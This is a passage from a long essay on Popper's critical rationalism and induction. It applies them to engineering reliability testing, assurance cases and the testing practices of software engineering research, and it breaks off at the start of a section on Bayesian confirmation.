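Popper thought that people should not rely on any theory, because nobody can show that a theory is true or reliable. But they still have to choose which theory to act on, and he thought they should prefer the best-tested one. It is the one that looks best after critical discussion, and he knew of nothing more rational than a well-conducted critical discussion.

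The American philosopher Wesley Salmon thought this answer either brought induction back or gave no reason at all. In *Rational Prediction*, Salmon (1981) points out that observation reports describe the past, so no prediction follows from them alone. To predict anything, people have to add a general claim, and many incompatible claims will fit what they have seen. For example, suppose beams of a certain design have broken at about 12 tonnes in every test so far. These results fit the claim that the beams always break at about 12 tonnes, but also the claim that they break at 12 tonnes until the end of this year and at 5 tonnes afterwards.

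Popper would choose between such claims by their corroboration, and would call the change at the end of the year ad hoc. But he also insisted that corroboration is only a report on past performance and "could not be used to predict future performance". Salmon argued that, if so, a well-corroborated theory may be the best explanation, but nobody has given a reason to expect better predictions from it. If its record is such a reason, Popper is inferring the future from the past.

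Popper's colleague John Watkins had answered an earlier version of this objection. He said it was rational to act on the better-corroborated theory because the person choosing has "nothing else to go on". Salmon replied that she could toss a coin, or pick the theory that takes fewer letters to write down. These are silly methods, but Watkins needed to explain why his was better. Saying that nothing is more rational than critical discussion doesn't help either, because if no way of predicting the future has any justification, people who trust fortune cookies can make the same claim for their method.

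Popper also tried leaving theories aside and considering only proposals for action. Rational people criticise a proposal before they adopt it, and a proposal that ignores the best-tested theories will not survive the criticism. When asked why critics should use these theories, he answered that people should adopt critical methods that have themselves survived severe criticism. This is the rule Salmon was questioning. He granted that "act on the best-tested theory" is not a prediction. But the rule still needs a defence, because people who follow it will make some predictions and not others.

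Ulrich agrees that Popper's answer presupposes induction, but adds that there may be no better solution than to use whatever has been most reliable so far. Even some of Popper's defenders accept part of the objection. Frederick (2020) argues in *Falsificationism and the Pragmatic Problem of Induction* that Popper solved the problem of induction but gave advice about action that is inconsistent with his solution.

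### Miller's reply

Popper's former pupil David Miller thinks Salmon was mistaken, but in *Some Hard Questions for Critical Rationalism* (2014) he partly blames Popper's own writings for the confusion. His main reply, in *Critical Rationalism in Theory and Practice* (2007), is that people use theories in all practical decisions as he thinks engineers do, to rule out courses of action rather than to generate them.

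An engineer who accepts that the beams break at 12 tonnes will drop a plan to put 15 tonnes on one. Nothing justifies the theory she used or the plan she is left with. She has guessed that both are right, and she should change her mind if someone finds a fault in either. Miller holds that her decision is more rational the more severely she and others have criticised all the alternatives.

This describes much engineering design well, but it does not answer Salmon's question. Suppose the engineer plans to put 8 tonnes on a beam next January. Her plan is compatible with the claim that the beams always break at 12 tonnes, but not with the claim that they will weaken at the end of the year. She still has to decide which claim to use in criticising the plan.

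Miller admits that other cases are difficult. He imagines someone with a headache choosing between aspirin and an untested cure (mackerel and marmalade macaroons). He writes that preferring aspirin because it has worked before "looks horribly like an appeal to induction", but he suspects that biochemistry rules out the macaroons anyway. He then supposes that researchers have tested both thoroughly, and that aspirin cures 99% of headaches and the macaroons 2%. In that case, no theory rules out the macaroons, because today's headache may be one of the 2%.

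Miller tentatively explains the preference for aspirin by comparing it to insurance. Insuring against a rare outcome costs less than insuring against a common one, so a prudent person buys the cheaper policy and then acts as if the common outcome will happen. He admits to "grave doubts" about this and asks his audience to explain why it is mistaken. One problem is that insurers charge less to cover rare outcomes because they expect them to stay rare, so the price already depends on an inference from the past.

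In 2014 Miller still conceded that critical rationalism, unlike its rival Bayesianism, had no extensively developed account of decisions under uncertainty and risk. Albert (2018), in *Critical Rationalism and Decision Theory*, looks for such an account in John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of choices between gambles with known probabilities. He links the theory to the view that a probability is a propensity, a physical tendency to produce an outcome. This might explain why someone who knows the propensities should take the aspirin, but she would have to estimate them from past cases and assume that they will not change.

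As a compromise, the philosopher Alan Musgrave agrees that nothing justifies a theory but thinks people can justify a policy of adopting theories that have survived criticism. Miller (2007), in *Overcoming the Justificationist Addiction*, objects that Musgrave admits that the case for his own approach is circular. Musgrave thinks that if Miller is right, critical rationalism is "another name for irrationalism". *David Miller and Rationality without "Good Reasons"?* also finds Miller's rejection of good reasons too radical, even by Popper's standards.

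Salmon's objection succeeds against Popper's answer. If a theory's record has no bearing on the future, the record can't be a reason to choose the theory for its predictions. But Salmon did not show that induction is justified, and Hume's argument is as much of a problem for inductivists as before. Miller's position is consistent, but only because he gives up the idea that a good record is a reason to expect success. An engineer choosing between a pump with a million hours of service and a new one with ten seems to need that idea, or something close to it.

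### Why societies require tests

Joseph Agassi, another former student of Popper's, thought that corroboration plays a different role in technology than in science. Scientists can propose an untested theory without endangering anyone, but people who sell an untested drug or open an untested bridge put others at risk. Societies therefore require tests first, and laws and institutions decide which tests are enough. On this view, a manufacturer that meets the standard has acted responsibly but has not proved that its product is safe. If the product fails, people can criticise the standard and change it.

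This fits engineering well. Staples notes that engineers often have a legal duty to document their reasons for an assurance, and investigators can review those reasons after an accident. He thinks investigators should judge the decision by what the engineers could have known when they made it. He also points out that a company may have to recall a product that has worked for all its users if the theory behind its assurance turns out to have no empirical support. The company can then no longer give the reasons that society requires.

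Agassi's account explains why engineers must test, but not why societies should choose these particular standards. Countries require carmakers to run crash tests rather than consult an astrologer because people expect a car that protects a dummy today to protect a driver tomorrow. Agassi can reply that people revise the standards after each disaster, but they expect the revised standards to prevent future disasters, which is again an inference from the past.

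### How many tests a promise takes

Standards for critical systems often include a number. Suppose the emergency shutdown system of a chemical plant must have less than one chance in 1,000 of failing on each demand, where a demand is an occasion when it has to act. If the chance of failure is p, the chance of passing n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The engineers want to do enough tests that a system right at the limit, with p = 0.001, would have at most a 1% chance of passing them all:

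0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.01

n ≥ ln 0.01 / ln 0.999 ≈ 4,602.9

They therefore need 4,603 tests without a failure. A system worse than the limit would be even less likely to pass.

For a system that runs continuously, such as an aircraft's flight controls, engineers use a failure rate per hour. If the rate is constant at λ, the chance of running for t hours without a failure is e^(−λt). For a rate of 10⁻⁹, or one failure in a billion hours:

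e^(−t/10⁹) ≤ 0.01

t ≥ 10⁹ × ln 100 ≈ 4.6 billion hours

At 8,766 hours a year, this is about 525,000 years. Running many copies at once shortens the wait:

| Failure rate per hour | Failure-free hours for 99% confidence | With one copy | With 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 4,605 | 6 months | 5 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ | 460,500 | 53 years | 19 days |
| 10⁻⁷ | 46 million | 5,250 years | 5 years |
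| 10⁻⁹ | 4.6 billion | 525,000 years | 525 years |

"99% confidence" means that a system that is not good enough would have failed at least one test 99% of the time. It does not mean that there is a 99% chance that the system is good enough. The testing was therefore severe in Mayo's sense, and a critical rationalist can accept the calculation as a measure of how severe it was.

Good systems can also fail such a test. A system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on each demand, ten times better than required, has a 37% chance of failing at least once in 4,603 demands. If the engineers then fix the fault, they have a different system and must start the test again.

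These calculations depend on several assumptions:

- The test demands are a random sample of the demands the system will meet in use.
- The result of one test does not affect another.
- The chance of failure stays the same.
- The oracle notices every failure.

The sorting program that drops repeated numbers shows why the sampling matters. It passed 10,000 tests on random lists, so by this formula its chance of failure on lists of that kind is below 0.05%, at 99% confidence. But if a school uses it to sort pupils' ages, nearly every list will contain a repeated number, so the program will almost always fail. The formula is deductive mathematics, but applying it to next year's inputs depends on a prediction that they will resemble the tests.

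The calculation also can't show that one failure in 1,000 demands is acceptable, because that is a value judgement. Ulrich objects that Popper's advice to act on the best-tested theory leaves out such judgements, though the people who live near the plant may care about them most.

### Butler and Finelli's argument

Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no practical amount of testing can establish the reliability required of the most critical software. They wrote that such systems typically needed a failure probability between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ on a mission of one to ten hours, and they called failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour "ultrareliability".

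Their main example is a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Testers would wait an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or more than a million years, to see it fail once. With 10,000 copies running at the same time, they would still wait 114 years, and they could rarely afford more than ten copies.

A statistician can fit a curve to a program's falling failure rate as programmers find and fix bugs, but extrapolating from it doesn't save testers time, because only the tests can show whether the trend continues. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% over six versions. Butler and Finelli calculated that if this trend continued, and the program handled one input a minute, the programmers would have to remove 17 bugs to get below 10⁻⁹ failures an hour. Finding the last bug alone would take about 22 billion test inputs on average, or 42 years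 of testing at 1,000 times normal speed.

Redundant programs don't avoid the problem either, because they may fail together, and showing that this happens rarely enough would take just as much testing.

Butler and Finelli concluded that in experiments on models of how such programs fail, "negative results are possible, but never positive results". Their conclusion resembles Popper's, but they thought testers don't have enough time, whereas Popper thought no amount of time would be enough to justify a prediction. They saw only two choices, to accept a less demanding requirement or to stop expecting experiments to show that systems meet the present one, and found neither "very appealing".

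Faster computers have weakened part of this argument. At one input a second, 4.6 billion hours is enough for about 17 trillion inputs. The developers of Cedar, the language for access rules, can run a test on both their production program and its model in 12 microseconds. At that speed, 1,000 processors would get through 17 trillion inputs in less than three days. The number of tests is no longer the main obstacle for a small program with an automatic oracle.

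The assumptions behind the test are now harder to meet than the required amount of testing. To support a claim of one failure in a billion hours, the test inputs would have to include very rare situations about as often as they occur in use, and nobody has records good enough to ensure that. A flight control program also depends on sensors, moving parts and the weather, which testers have to simulate. If the simulation leaves out a kind of icing that happens once in 100 million flying hours, running it for longer will not show how the program handles that icing.

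### What engineers do instead

Engineers therefore give assurances about critical systems without testing them to this standard. They use large margins, follow rules that have worked before, analyse designs and write arguments for others to criticise.

A safety factor is a margin for whatever the engineers have got wrong. For the Hyatt Regency walkways, the building code implied a factor of about 1.67. Nobody had noticed that the original design fell far short of that, but because of the margin, the original design would still have held on the evening of the collapse.

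An engineer who uses a safety factor is planning for her own mistakes, which is in the spirit of critical rationalism. But she also does the opposite of Popper's bold scientist, because she promises less than her theory predicts so that the promise is less likely to be false. Engineers usually choose the size of the factor from experience of how much materials and loads vary, so it rests on inductive inference. Staples adds that extra strength can make an artefact heavier and more expensive, so engineers can't just choose a huge factor.

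Building codes and technical standards similarly combine learning from mistakes with induction. Committees often change them after a disaster, but engineers also trust them because most structures that follow them have stood up. Staples notes that pointing to a profession's standards does not explain how the profession became confident enough to adopt them.

Critical rationalists accept proofs about a design because they are deductive. But engineers who rely on such a proof still have to predict that the machine and its surroundings will match the proof's assumptions in ten years.

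Engineers also calculate the risk of a whole system from the failure rates of its parts. Suppose a plant has two shutdown valves that each fail on one demand in 10,000. If they fail independently, both will fail on one demand in 100 million. But suppose there is also one chance in 1,000 that the engineers have misunderstood the plant so badly that both valves will fail on 1% of demands. This adds a one in 100,000 risk that both will fail on a given demand, a thousand times the calculated figure. Staples makes this point generally: in highly redundant systems, what engineers don't know can easily matter more than random failures of the parts. The failure rates come from past records, but the one chance in 1,000 is little more than a guess.

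### Arguments built from doubts

Engineers of critical systems often have to write an assurance case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough. People writing these arguments tend to collect evidence in favour. To counter this tendency, John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed eliminative argumentation. Engineers list every reason they can think of to doubt a claim, then try to remove the doubts one at a time.

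Here is how they might begin for the claim that a shutdown valve will close within two seconds when the pressure gets too high:

| Doubt | What it casts doubt on | How engineers could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| The valve may stick after a year without moving. | The claim | Leave several valves open for a year, then test them. |
| The pressure sensor may read too low. | The claim | Compare it with a sensor of a different type. |
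| The test records may belong to an older model. | The evidence | Check the serial numbers. |
| The valve passed at 20°C but may be slower at −20°C. | The step from the evidence to the claim | Repeat the tests in a cold chamber. |

If the engineers remove three of the four doubts, they record their confidence as 3|4. This does not mean a 75% chance that the claim is true, because the remaining doubt might be the one that matters.

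In practice this is close to what Popper recommended, since the engineers look for ways the claim could be false and test each one. But the method's inventors describe it as a form of induction, in which confidence in the claim grows as engineers remove doubts. A critical rationalist could do the same work and would object only to becoming more confident as a result. The method also has a practical problem, because nobody can be sure that the list of doubts is complete. The people who approved the new walkway rods at the Hyatt Regency might have written a long list without noticing that the nuts would carry twice the load.

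Assurance 2.0, a method proposed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, also requires engineers to search for doubts and encourages them to write a case against the system. Engineers should make the steps of the argument deductive wherever they can, so that any remaining uncertainty lies in the evidence and in explicit assumptions. They should also prefer evidence that would be unlikely if the claim were false, much as Popper and Mayo would.

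In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby aim for a justification so thorough that no further doubt would change the decision to use the system. Popper denied that anyone could have such a justification for a claim about the world. Engineers could still use the method to expose an assurance to criticism and accept that the result is a well-criticised guess, though they might find this harder to explain to people the system could harm.

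Staples recommends that engineers base each assurance on the best unrefuted theory that supports it, preferably one that has survived severe tests. He uses critical rationalism as his model of engineering, but concedes that it is not "an entirely satisfactory basis" for investigating assurance. Popper never managed to explain how far passing tests supports a theory, and his attempt to define how close a theory is to the truth failed.

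Staples thinks Mayo's philosophy may be more promising, because it sometimes lets people treat the correctness of a hypothesis as a matter of its reliability. He doubts that it can deal with uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge. For the shutdown system, engineers can use Mayo's approach to calculate the probability that 4,603 tests would have exposed a one-in-1,000 chance of failure, but not the probability that they have left out a kind of emergency that the plant will one day have.

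## How far researchers test their own and one another's claims

Regulators can require an engineer to record her doubts about a shutdown valve, but researchers mostly decide for themselves how hard to test a claim. Many who mention Popper may not work as he recommended.

### What researchers say

Ulrich calls critical rationalism "today's dominating model for research". Mao and colleagues quote the claim, from a 2010 article on information systems, that Popper's falsification "dominates much of our research today". Mendez, Avgeriou and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Empirical Research Methods in Software Engineering*, cite Popper for the rule that a theory is scientific only if its hypotheses are falsifiable.

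These statements are weak evidence of what researchers do. Ulrich gives no figures, and he thinks that much quantitative research still follows the older positivist model. Mendez and colleagues also recommend using induction to build theories and repeating studies to gain confidence in them, neither of which Popper would have accepted.

Mao and colleagues found 100 papers in eight information systems journals, of which 46 name Popper, 32 others mention falsification, and the remaining 22 mention corroboration. The count shows that Popper's vocabulary is in use, but not how common it is, which would require the total number of papers in those journals. Some of the 100 criticise Popper, and "corroboration" is also an everyday word for supporting evidence. The search also missed researchers who follow Popper second-hand, by citing a 1989 methods article that drew heavily on him. Nor can it show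 whether anyone tested a claim severely. Mao and colleagues themselves complain that many statistical studies presented as falsifying theories don't do so in Popper's sense.

### What surveys of papers found

Other surveys have counted how many papers test what they claim. In *Experimental Evaluation in Computer Science*, Lukowicz, Heinz and colleagues (1994) classified 403 articles, nearly all from the early 1990s. These included a random sample of 50 articles published by the ACM, a large society of computing researchers, and articles from two journals in other fields for comparison. Most of the 403 articles proposed a design, such as a new system or technique, whose advantages nobody could prove mathematically. The researchers measured how much space each of these gave to experiments, excluding demonstrations because their outcome is known in advance.

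In the random sample, 40% of the papers that needed an experimental evaluation had none. The share was over half in journals related to software engineering, but only 15% in *Optical Engineering* and 12% in *Neural Computation*. When two classifiers judged the same article, they disagreed about one time in five, but mostly over borderline categories, so their disagreement probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

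Only four of the 403 articles stated a hypothesis and tested it. This is less serious than it seems, because such articles were also extremely rare in the optics journal, and researchers can test a theory without calling it a hypothesis. Someone who measures whether a new compiler produces faster programs, for example, is testing an engineering theory.

Ramesh et al. (2004) found a similar pattern in 628 papers from 13 computing journals. About 79% mainly proposed something and 11% mainly evaluated something. Only seven papers were classed as deductive evaluation, the category closest to Popper's method, and all came from two journals, one on human–computer interaction and one on computer graphics. But Ramesh et al. put each paper in only one category, so a paper that proposed an algorithm and then tested it thoroughly counted as a proposal.

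The longest series of figures is for software engineering. Zelkowitz and Wallace (1997) surveyed more than 600 papers, and Zelkowitz (2008), in *An update to experimental models for validating computer technology*, added papers from 2000 and 2005. These are the shares of research papers in each group, calculated from his counts:

| Year | Research papers | Some validation | Assertion only | No experiment |
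|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 228 | 29% | 35% | 27% |
| 1990 | 195 | 33% | 37% | 19% |
| 1995 | 139 | 52% | 29% | 12% |
| 2000 | 159 | 42% | 16% | 34% |
| 2005 | 140 | 63% | 19% | 16% |

The rest were purely theoretical. An "assertion" is a token test. Zelkowitz's example is a paper on a new programming language that shows only that people can write programs in it. This verifies a "there is" statement but doesn't test whether the language solves the problem it was invented for.

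Zelkowitz concluded that the situation was improving, and the figures support this, apart from a setback in 2000. But he counted a paper as validated if it stated a hypothesis, even indirectly, and described some way of checking it, however good or bad the check was. In 2005, 21% of papers used case studies and only about 7% used controlled experiments. The share of papers that tested a claim severely must have been well below 63%.

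Computing as a whole may have changed less. *Empirical evaluation in Computer Science research published by ACM* (2009) repeats part of the survey by Lukowicz and colleagues on 147 papers from 2005. Of the papers proposing a design, 33% had no evaluation, compared with 40% in the earlier survey, but with samples this small the difference could easily be due to chance. Of all 147 papers, 4.7% tested hypotheses.

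In machine learning, *A Study of Experimental Evaluations of Neural Network Learning Algorithms* (Prechelt, 1994) examined 113 then-recent articles. One third of them did not test their algorithm on any realistic problem, and one third did not compare it numerically with an older one. Only 6% reported results on more than one problem with real-world data. Researchers now routinely compare methods on shared benchmarks, so these figures no longer describe the field. But an evaluation can still be inadequate, since the difference between two single training runs may be due only to chance.

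Mendez and colleagues report that software engineering's leading journal and conference now expect an empirical evaluation of nearly every new idea. This makes it hard for authors to leave out a test, but they can still choose a weak one.

### Programming languages and bugs on GitHub

Researchers also test one another's claims, though less often. One of the best-known disputes in software engineering began in 2014, when Baishakhi Ray, Daryl Posnett, Vladimir Filkov and Premkumar Devanbu asked whether some programming languages are associated with more bugs than others. They used 729 projects from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They counted a commit (a recorded change to the code) as a bug fix if its description contained a word such as "bug", "fix" or "error". They compared the languages, adjusting for each project's age, size, number of developers and number of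 commits. Eleven of the 17 languages had significantly more or fewer bug fixes than average. For example, C++ had more and Haskell fewer. The team described the differences as small.

Berger, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2019), in *On the Impact of Programming Languages on Code Quality*, began by repeating the main analysis on the original data, which Ray's team had given them. They found statistically significant results for ten languages instead of eleven. This difference is doubtful, because they left out PHP, whose p-value of 0.009 was below the original limit of 0.05. They could not repeat two of the original study's four analyses, partly because they didn't have the code.

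They then looked at the data more closely and found serious faults. The earliest TypeScript commit was dated 2003, years before the language existed. GitHub's software had misclassified translation files as TypeScript programs because the names of both end in ".ts". For V8, a program written mostly in C++, the data contained 2,907 JavaScript commits and seven C++ ones. The JavaScript commits were tests for bugs in the missing C++ code, so bugs in C++ were counted against JavaScript.

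The labels were also unreliable. Ten professional developers examined 400 commits, with three judging each one. By majority vote, they found that 36% of the commits labelled as bug fixes were not bug fixes, and that 11% of the others were bug fixes the keywords had missed. One mislabelled commit had the description "Add lazyness to infix operators", which contains the letters "fix". If the 36% rate applied to all 517,770 commits labelled as bug fixes in the cleaned data, about 186,000 of those labels were wrong.

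Finally, Berger and colleagues objected that the original team had tested many languages without correcting for the number of tests. Sixteen independent tests at the 5% level have a 56% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Berger and colleagues applied the Bonferroni correction, dividing a 1% significance threshold by the number of tests. After they also allowed for wrong labels, only four languages still differed significantly from the average.

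In *Rebuttal to Berger et al., TOPLAS 2019*, Ray, Devanbu and Filkov (2019) replied that the critics had largely confirmed their results. They had already corrected the TypeScript error, and their 2017 journal version claimed significant results for only nine languages. They thought the Bonferroni correction was much too strict. Berger and colleagues had also tried a milder correction, which limits the average share of false alarms among the significant results. With that correction and the usual 5% limit, seven of the nine languages were still significant. The other two, PHP and Python, narrowly missed the limit, with adjusted p-values of 0.075.

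| Analysis | Languages that differed significantly |
|---|---|
| Original study, 2014 | 11 |
| Journal version, 2017 | 9 |
| Repetition with the original data, 2019 | 10 |
| Cleaned data, milder correction, 5% limit | 7 |
| Cleaned data, Bonferroni correction, 1% limit, allowance for wrong labels | 4 |

Ray and colleagues are right that the choice of statistical rule explains much of the drop from seven to four. With the milder correction, the adjusted p-value was 0.017 for C and 0.013 for Objective-C, so both are significant at the 5% level but not at the 1% level. Their argument about the labels is less convincing. They rechecked 12 of the commits that the developers had rejected and judged ten to be real bug fixes, but didn't explain how they chose the 12.

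Neither side solved the labelling problem. Berger and colleagues adjusted for labelling errors by assuming that the keywords are wrong equally often in every language. If Haskell programmers were less likely than C++ programmers to write "fix" when they correct a mistake, Haskell would seem to have fewer bugs, and none of these adjustments would remove the difference.

The critics answered with *FSE/CACM Rebuttal²* (2019), maintaining their objections. *Applying Bayesian Analysis Guidelines to Empirical Software Engineering Data* (2021) then reanalysed the data with different statistics, mainly to demonstrate the method. It highlights how much projects differ for reasons other than language, but it reuses the original dataset, as the earlier analyses did. Nobody in this exchange tested the claim on new projects, which would have been a more severe test than reanalysing the old ones.

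The surviving claim is only that a few languages were associated with slightly more or fewer commits labelled as bug fixes, and both sides accept that even these differences may not be real. Many readers had drawn a much stronger conclusion. Berger and colleagues found 30 papers that cited the 2014 study and discussed its results, and the wording in 26 of them implied that the languages caused the difference. Two of the 26 were by members of the original team, who had warned against this reading.

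Critical rationalism worked fairly well here. The original team shared its data, outsiders found real errors, and the two sides ended up disagreeing less about the numbers than their tone suggests. But the criticism took five years, and meanwhile other researchers used the same keyword method in their own studies. *A Call for Critically Rethinking and Reforming Data Analysis* (2025) notes that software engineering researchers were already worried in 2006 about colleagues who copied methods along with their flaws.

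### Looking for confirmation

Popper admitted that few people try hard to overthrow their own solutions, and psychologists have found much the same. In 1960 Peter Wason told students in London that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. Someone who guesses "even numbers going up by two" will often try 8, 10, 12 and be told that it fits. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order, so trying 1, 2, 10 would have refuted the guess.

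Software testers behave similarly. In *A controlled experiment on time pressure and confirmation bias in functional software testing*, Iflaah Salman, Burak Turhan and Sira Vegas (2019) asked 42 graduate students to design tests from a specification. Whether or not they were short of time, the students wrote significantly more tests to check that the program did what the specification described than tests that went beyond it. Some of this is sensible, since a program has to do what the specification asks, but a tester who enters only valid dates won't find out how the program handles an invalid one, such as 31 February.

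Researchers can also be biased in how they treat their results. Wright (2006) observes in *Motivation, Design, and Ubiquity* that when an experiment with software unexpectedly refutes a hypothesis, researchers tend to suspect a programming error and look for one. He asks them to be equally suspicious of success. Even if errors in a team's scripts are as likely to raise a new method's score as to lower it, a team that checks its scripts only after disappointing results will remove the errors that lower the score and leave those that raise it in the published work.

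In *The role and value of replication in empirical software engineering results*, Shepperd, Counsell and Ajienka reviewed 28 articles that reported replications in two areas of software engineering. The odds of confirming the original result were more than eight times as high when researchers repeated their own work as when independent researchers did it. Independent replication was clearly the harder test, though bias needn't explain the whole difference, because the original researchers may have known details that they never wrote down.

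AI models are also biased judges of their own research. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. The models tended to rely on their first attempts, had trouble picking out the key findings, and preferred their own output to better work by people. A model's criticism of its own paper is therefore closer to self-review than to independent review.

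### Making criticism harder to avoid

Since people are poor critics of their own work, journals and conferences have tried to build criticism into their procedures. One method is the registered report, in which a journal reviews a study's plan and agrees to publish the result whatever it is. In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Lakens compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. Of the ordinary papers, 96% supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of the registered reports.

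The effect is striking but may be exaggerated, because researchers may choose registered reports when they are less sure of their hypothesis. Some software engineering conferences have accepted such reports since 2020. A registered plan would have helped in the GitHub dispute by fixing the significance threshold and the correction before anyone saw the results, but it would not have revealed that the TypeScript files were translations.

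Registered reports also give researchers a way to publish negative results. Lukowicz and colleagues quote a 1994 complaint that researchers could not publish reports of algorithms performing badly in tests. If only successes appear in print, readers can't tell a claim that passed every test from one that passed two out of twenty.

Some conferences also review artefacts, meaning the code and data behind a paper, and award badges to those that meet their standards. Muttakin, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *The State of Open Science in Software Engineering Research*, checked how useful such material is. They looked at 1,372 papers from ICSE, the main conference in the field. The share with a link to an artefact rose from 56% in 2015 to 91% in 2024. They then took 100 artefacts that contained something to run and spent about 650 hours on them:

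| Result | Artefacts |
|---|---|
| Ran completely | 40 |
| … without any changes | 13 |
| … and reproduced the original results | 14 |
| Ran partly | 24 |
| Did not run | 36 |

Badges do not guarantee that an artefact will work for other users. One artefact from 2023 had badges for being available and reusable, but a user who tried to run it reported repeated errors.

The 86 artefacts that didn't fully reproduce their papers' results don't refute those papers, because a missing file or a newer library version could be to blame. This is the Duhem–Quine problem again. Muttakin and colleagues also stopped work on any undocumented artefact after two hours, though its authors might have got it working.

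Successfully rerunning a study doesn't prove much either, because the same code run on the same data will repeat the same mistakes. When Berger and colleagues repeated the GitHub analysis, they reproduced the finding that TypeScript had unusually few bug fixes. Only by looking at the data did they discover that translation files had been counted as TypeScript code. An artefact is useful mainly because it lets critics inspect the data in this way. A badge shows at most that a reviewer found the material in order.

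In theoretical computer science, where most claims are theorems, researchers now worry that authors may not understand their own papers. The committee of STOC, a leading conference, writes in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee now limits each author to five submissions, makes the submissions public with the authors' names, and requires a video in which an author explains the work. In November 2026 the public list had 1,665 entries, about twice the number submitted to each of the previous two conferences.

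Publishing the submissions exposes them to many more critics than a committee could recruit. The video tests the author rather than the theorem, since someone can explain a false proof fluently or a correct one badly. But De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in 1979 that mathematicians come to trust a proof partly by retelling it to one another. The new rule requires at least one person to explain the proof before the reviewers see the paper, and that person may find a gap while doing so.

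## Why critical rationalism persists and when a rival serves better

Researchers often choose weak tests, so critical rationalism may describe their work badly or may not suit every question they ask. We can compare it with its rivals by asking how people using each would find out whether an AI coding assistant reduces defects.

Liu (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, ran automatic code checkers before and after each of 302,600 changes that AI assistants wrote for 6,299 software projects. Of the problems that Liu traced to the assistants, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the code. The assistants do introduce some lasting problems, but we can't tell whether they make software better or worse without the same figures for changes written by people.

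Researchers also have to decide what a defect is. Ralph, Kuutila and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Software Metrology*, point out that one research team defined a bug as a "request for corrective code maintenance", while the engineering organisation IEEE has four definitions, none of which mentions requests. A fault that no user reports therefore counts as a bug under only some of these definitions. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (2026), a review of earlier studies, found no standard way to assess AI-generated code.

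| Approach | How a researcher might study the assistant | What counts as a result | A question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical rationalism | State how large a cut in defects to expect, then try to refute the claim | A refutation, or survival of a severe test | Does the product do what its makers promise? |
| Bayesian confirmation | Give each hypothesis a probability and update it as defects come in | New probabilities for the hypotheses | How confident should a buyer be today? |
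| Kuhn's normal science | Run the field's accepted benchmark on a new assistant | A solution that colleagues accept by shared standards | How much better is this year's model? |
| Interpretivism | Interview developers about their work with the assistant | A coherent account of what it means to them | Why do reviewers trust its code? |
| Pragmatism | Try it in a few teams, with any method that helps | A change that proves useful | Should this company keep it? |
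| Critical realism | Look for the process that adds or prevents defects | An explanation of how the effect comes about | Why does it help one team and harm another? |
| Design science | Build a modified assistant and evaluate it | A working tool and what its makers learned | How could an assistant make fewer mistakes? |

Kuhn described how scientists work rather than recommending a method, and design science is a research strategy compatible with any of the philosophies.

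### Is generalising from a sample induction?

Suppose the makers of a coding assistant claim that it cuts defects by at least a fifth. A company randomly assigns half of a set of code changes to be written with the assistant and half without it. Over the next three months, people find 160 defects in the changes written with it and 240 in the others. If the true cut were exactly a fifth and the defects were independent, there would be only about a 4% chance that 160 or fewer of the 400 defects came from the assistant's half, so the claim has survived a fairly severe test.

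Mao and colleagues' strongest argument against Popper is that researchers need to generalize from the cases they have studied to cases they haven't. One of their examples is a study that generalizes from 200 users of a technology to users in general, and another generalizes from 20 interviews at two Swedish banks to other banks. Both are inductive inferences, which Popper rejected. Mao and colleagues argue that statistical studies would be pointless without such inferences. They also show that some people in their field have accepted Popper's rejection of induction. Two methodologists wrote in 1999 that "inductive generalizing is not a valid scientific procedure".

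Mao and colleagues propose "inductive fallibilism" instead. Researchers may generalise from their observations, as long as they accept that any generalisation could be wrong. They should therefore look for more cases, repeat studies and publish negative results. On this view, whether induction can be justified is a problem for philosophers and has little bearing on scientific practice.

A critical rationalist can reply that the general claim came first, so nobody had to infer it from the sample. The makers said what their assistant would do, and the experiment could have refuted them. This reply works well for a claim stated in advance, but less well if a researcher with no prior claim finds a third fewer defects in a sample and reports that assistants cut defects by a third. The critical rationalist has to call that report a new conjecture, which still needs a test.

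Gelman and Shalizi (2010) offer a second reply in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*. Suppose an auditor wants to know how many of the 100,000 changes that a company made with the assistant last year contain a certain fault. She picks 1,000 at random and finds the fault in 40. If 6% or more of all the changes had the fault, fewer than one random sample in 100 would contain 40 or fewer faulty changes. This follows from the mathematics of random sampling and doesn't assume that unseen cases resemble seen ones. Gelman and Shalizi conclude that the case against induction is "pretty much right", and that statistical models let people use deduction to draw what look like inductive inferences.

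The auditor still has to decide that her sample is not one of the rare misleading ones. Her calculation also doesn't cover next year's changes, when the assistant may use a different AI model. Gelman and Shalizi borrow an example from the philosopher John Norton that shows what she would need. A chemist can learn the melting point of bismuth from very few samples because she already knows that pure samples of an element share their physical properties. Nobody has comparable knowledge about successive AI models.

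Mao and colleagues are right that a ban on generalising would leave most research with little content, but critical rationalists can describe most generalising as conjecture and test, or as deduction from random sampling. Neither description gives an engineer a reason to rely on last year's result next year, which is the problem of pragmatic preference again. Inductive fallibilism doesn't either, since its proponents set aside the question of justification. The two views still lead to somewhat different advice. Mao and colleagues would rather generalise from five cases than from one, other things being equal, whereas Popper would have preferred a single bank very unlike the first two, because the claim is more likely to fail there.

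### Bayesian confirmation and its critics

A Bayesian starts with a probability for each hypothesis and revises it with Bayes's theorem:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the data under H₁ / probability of the data under H₀)

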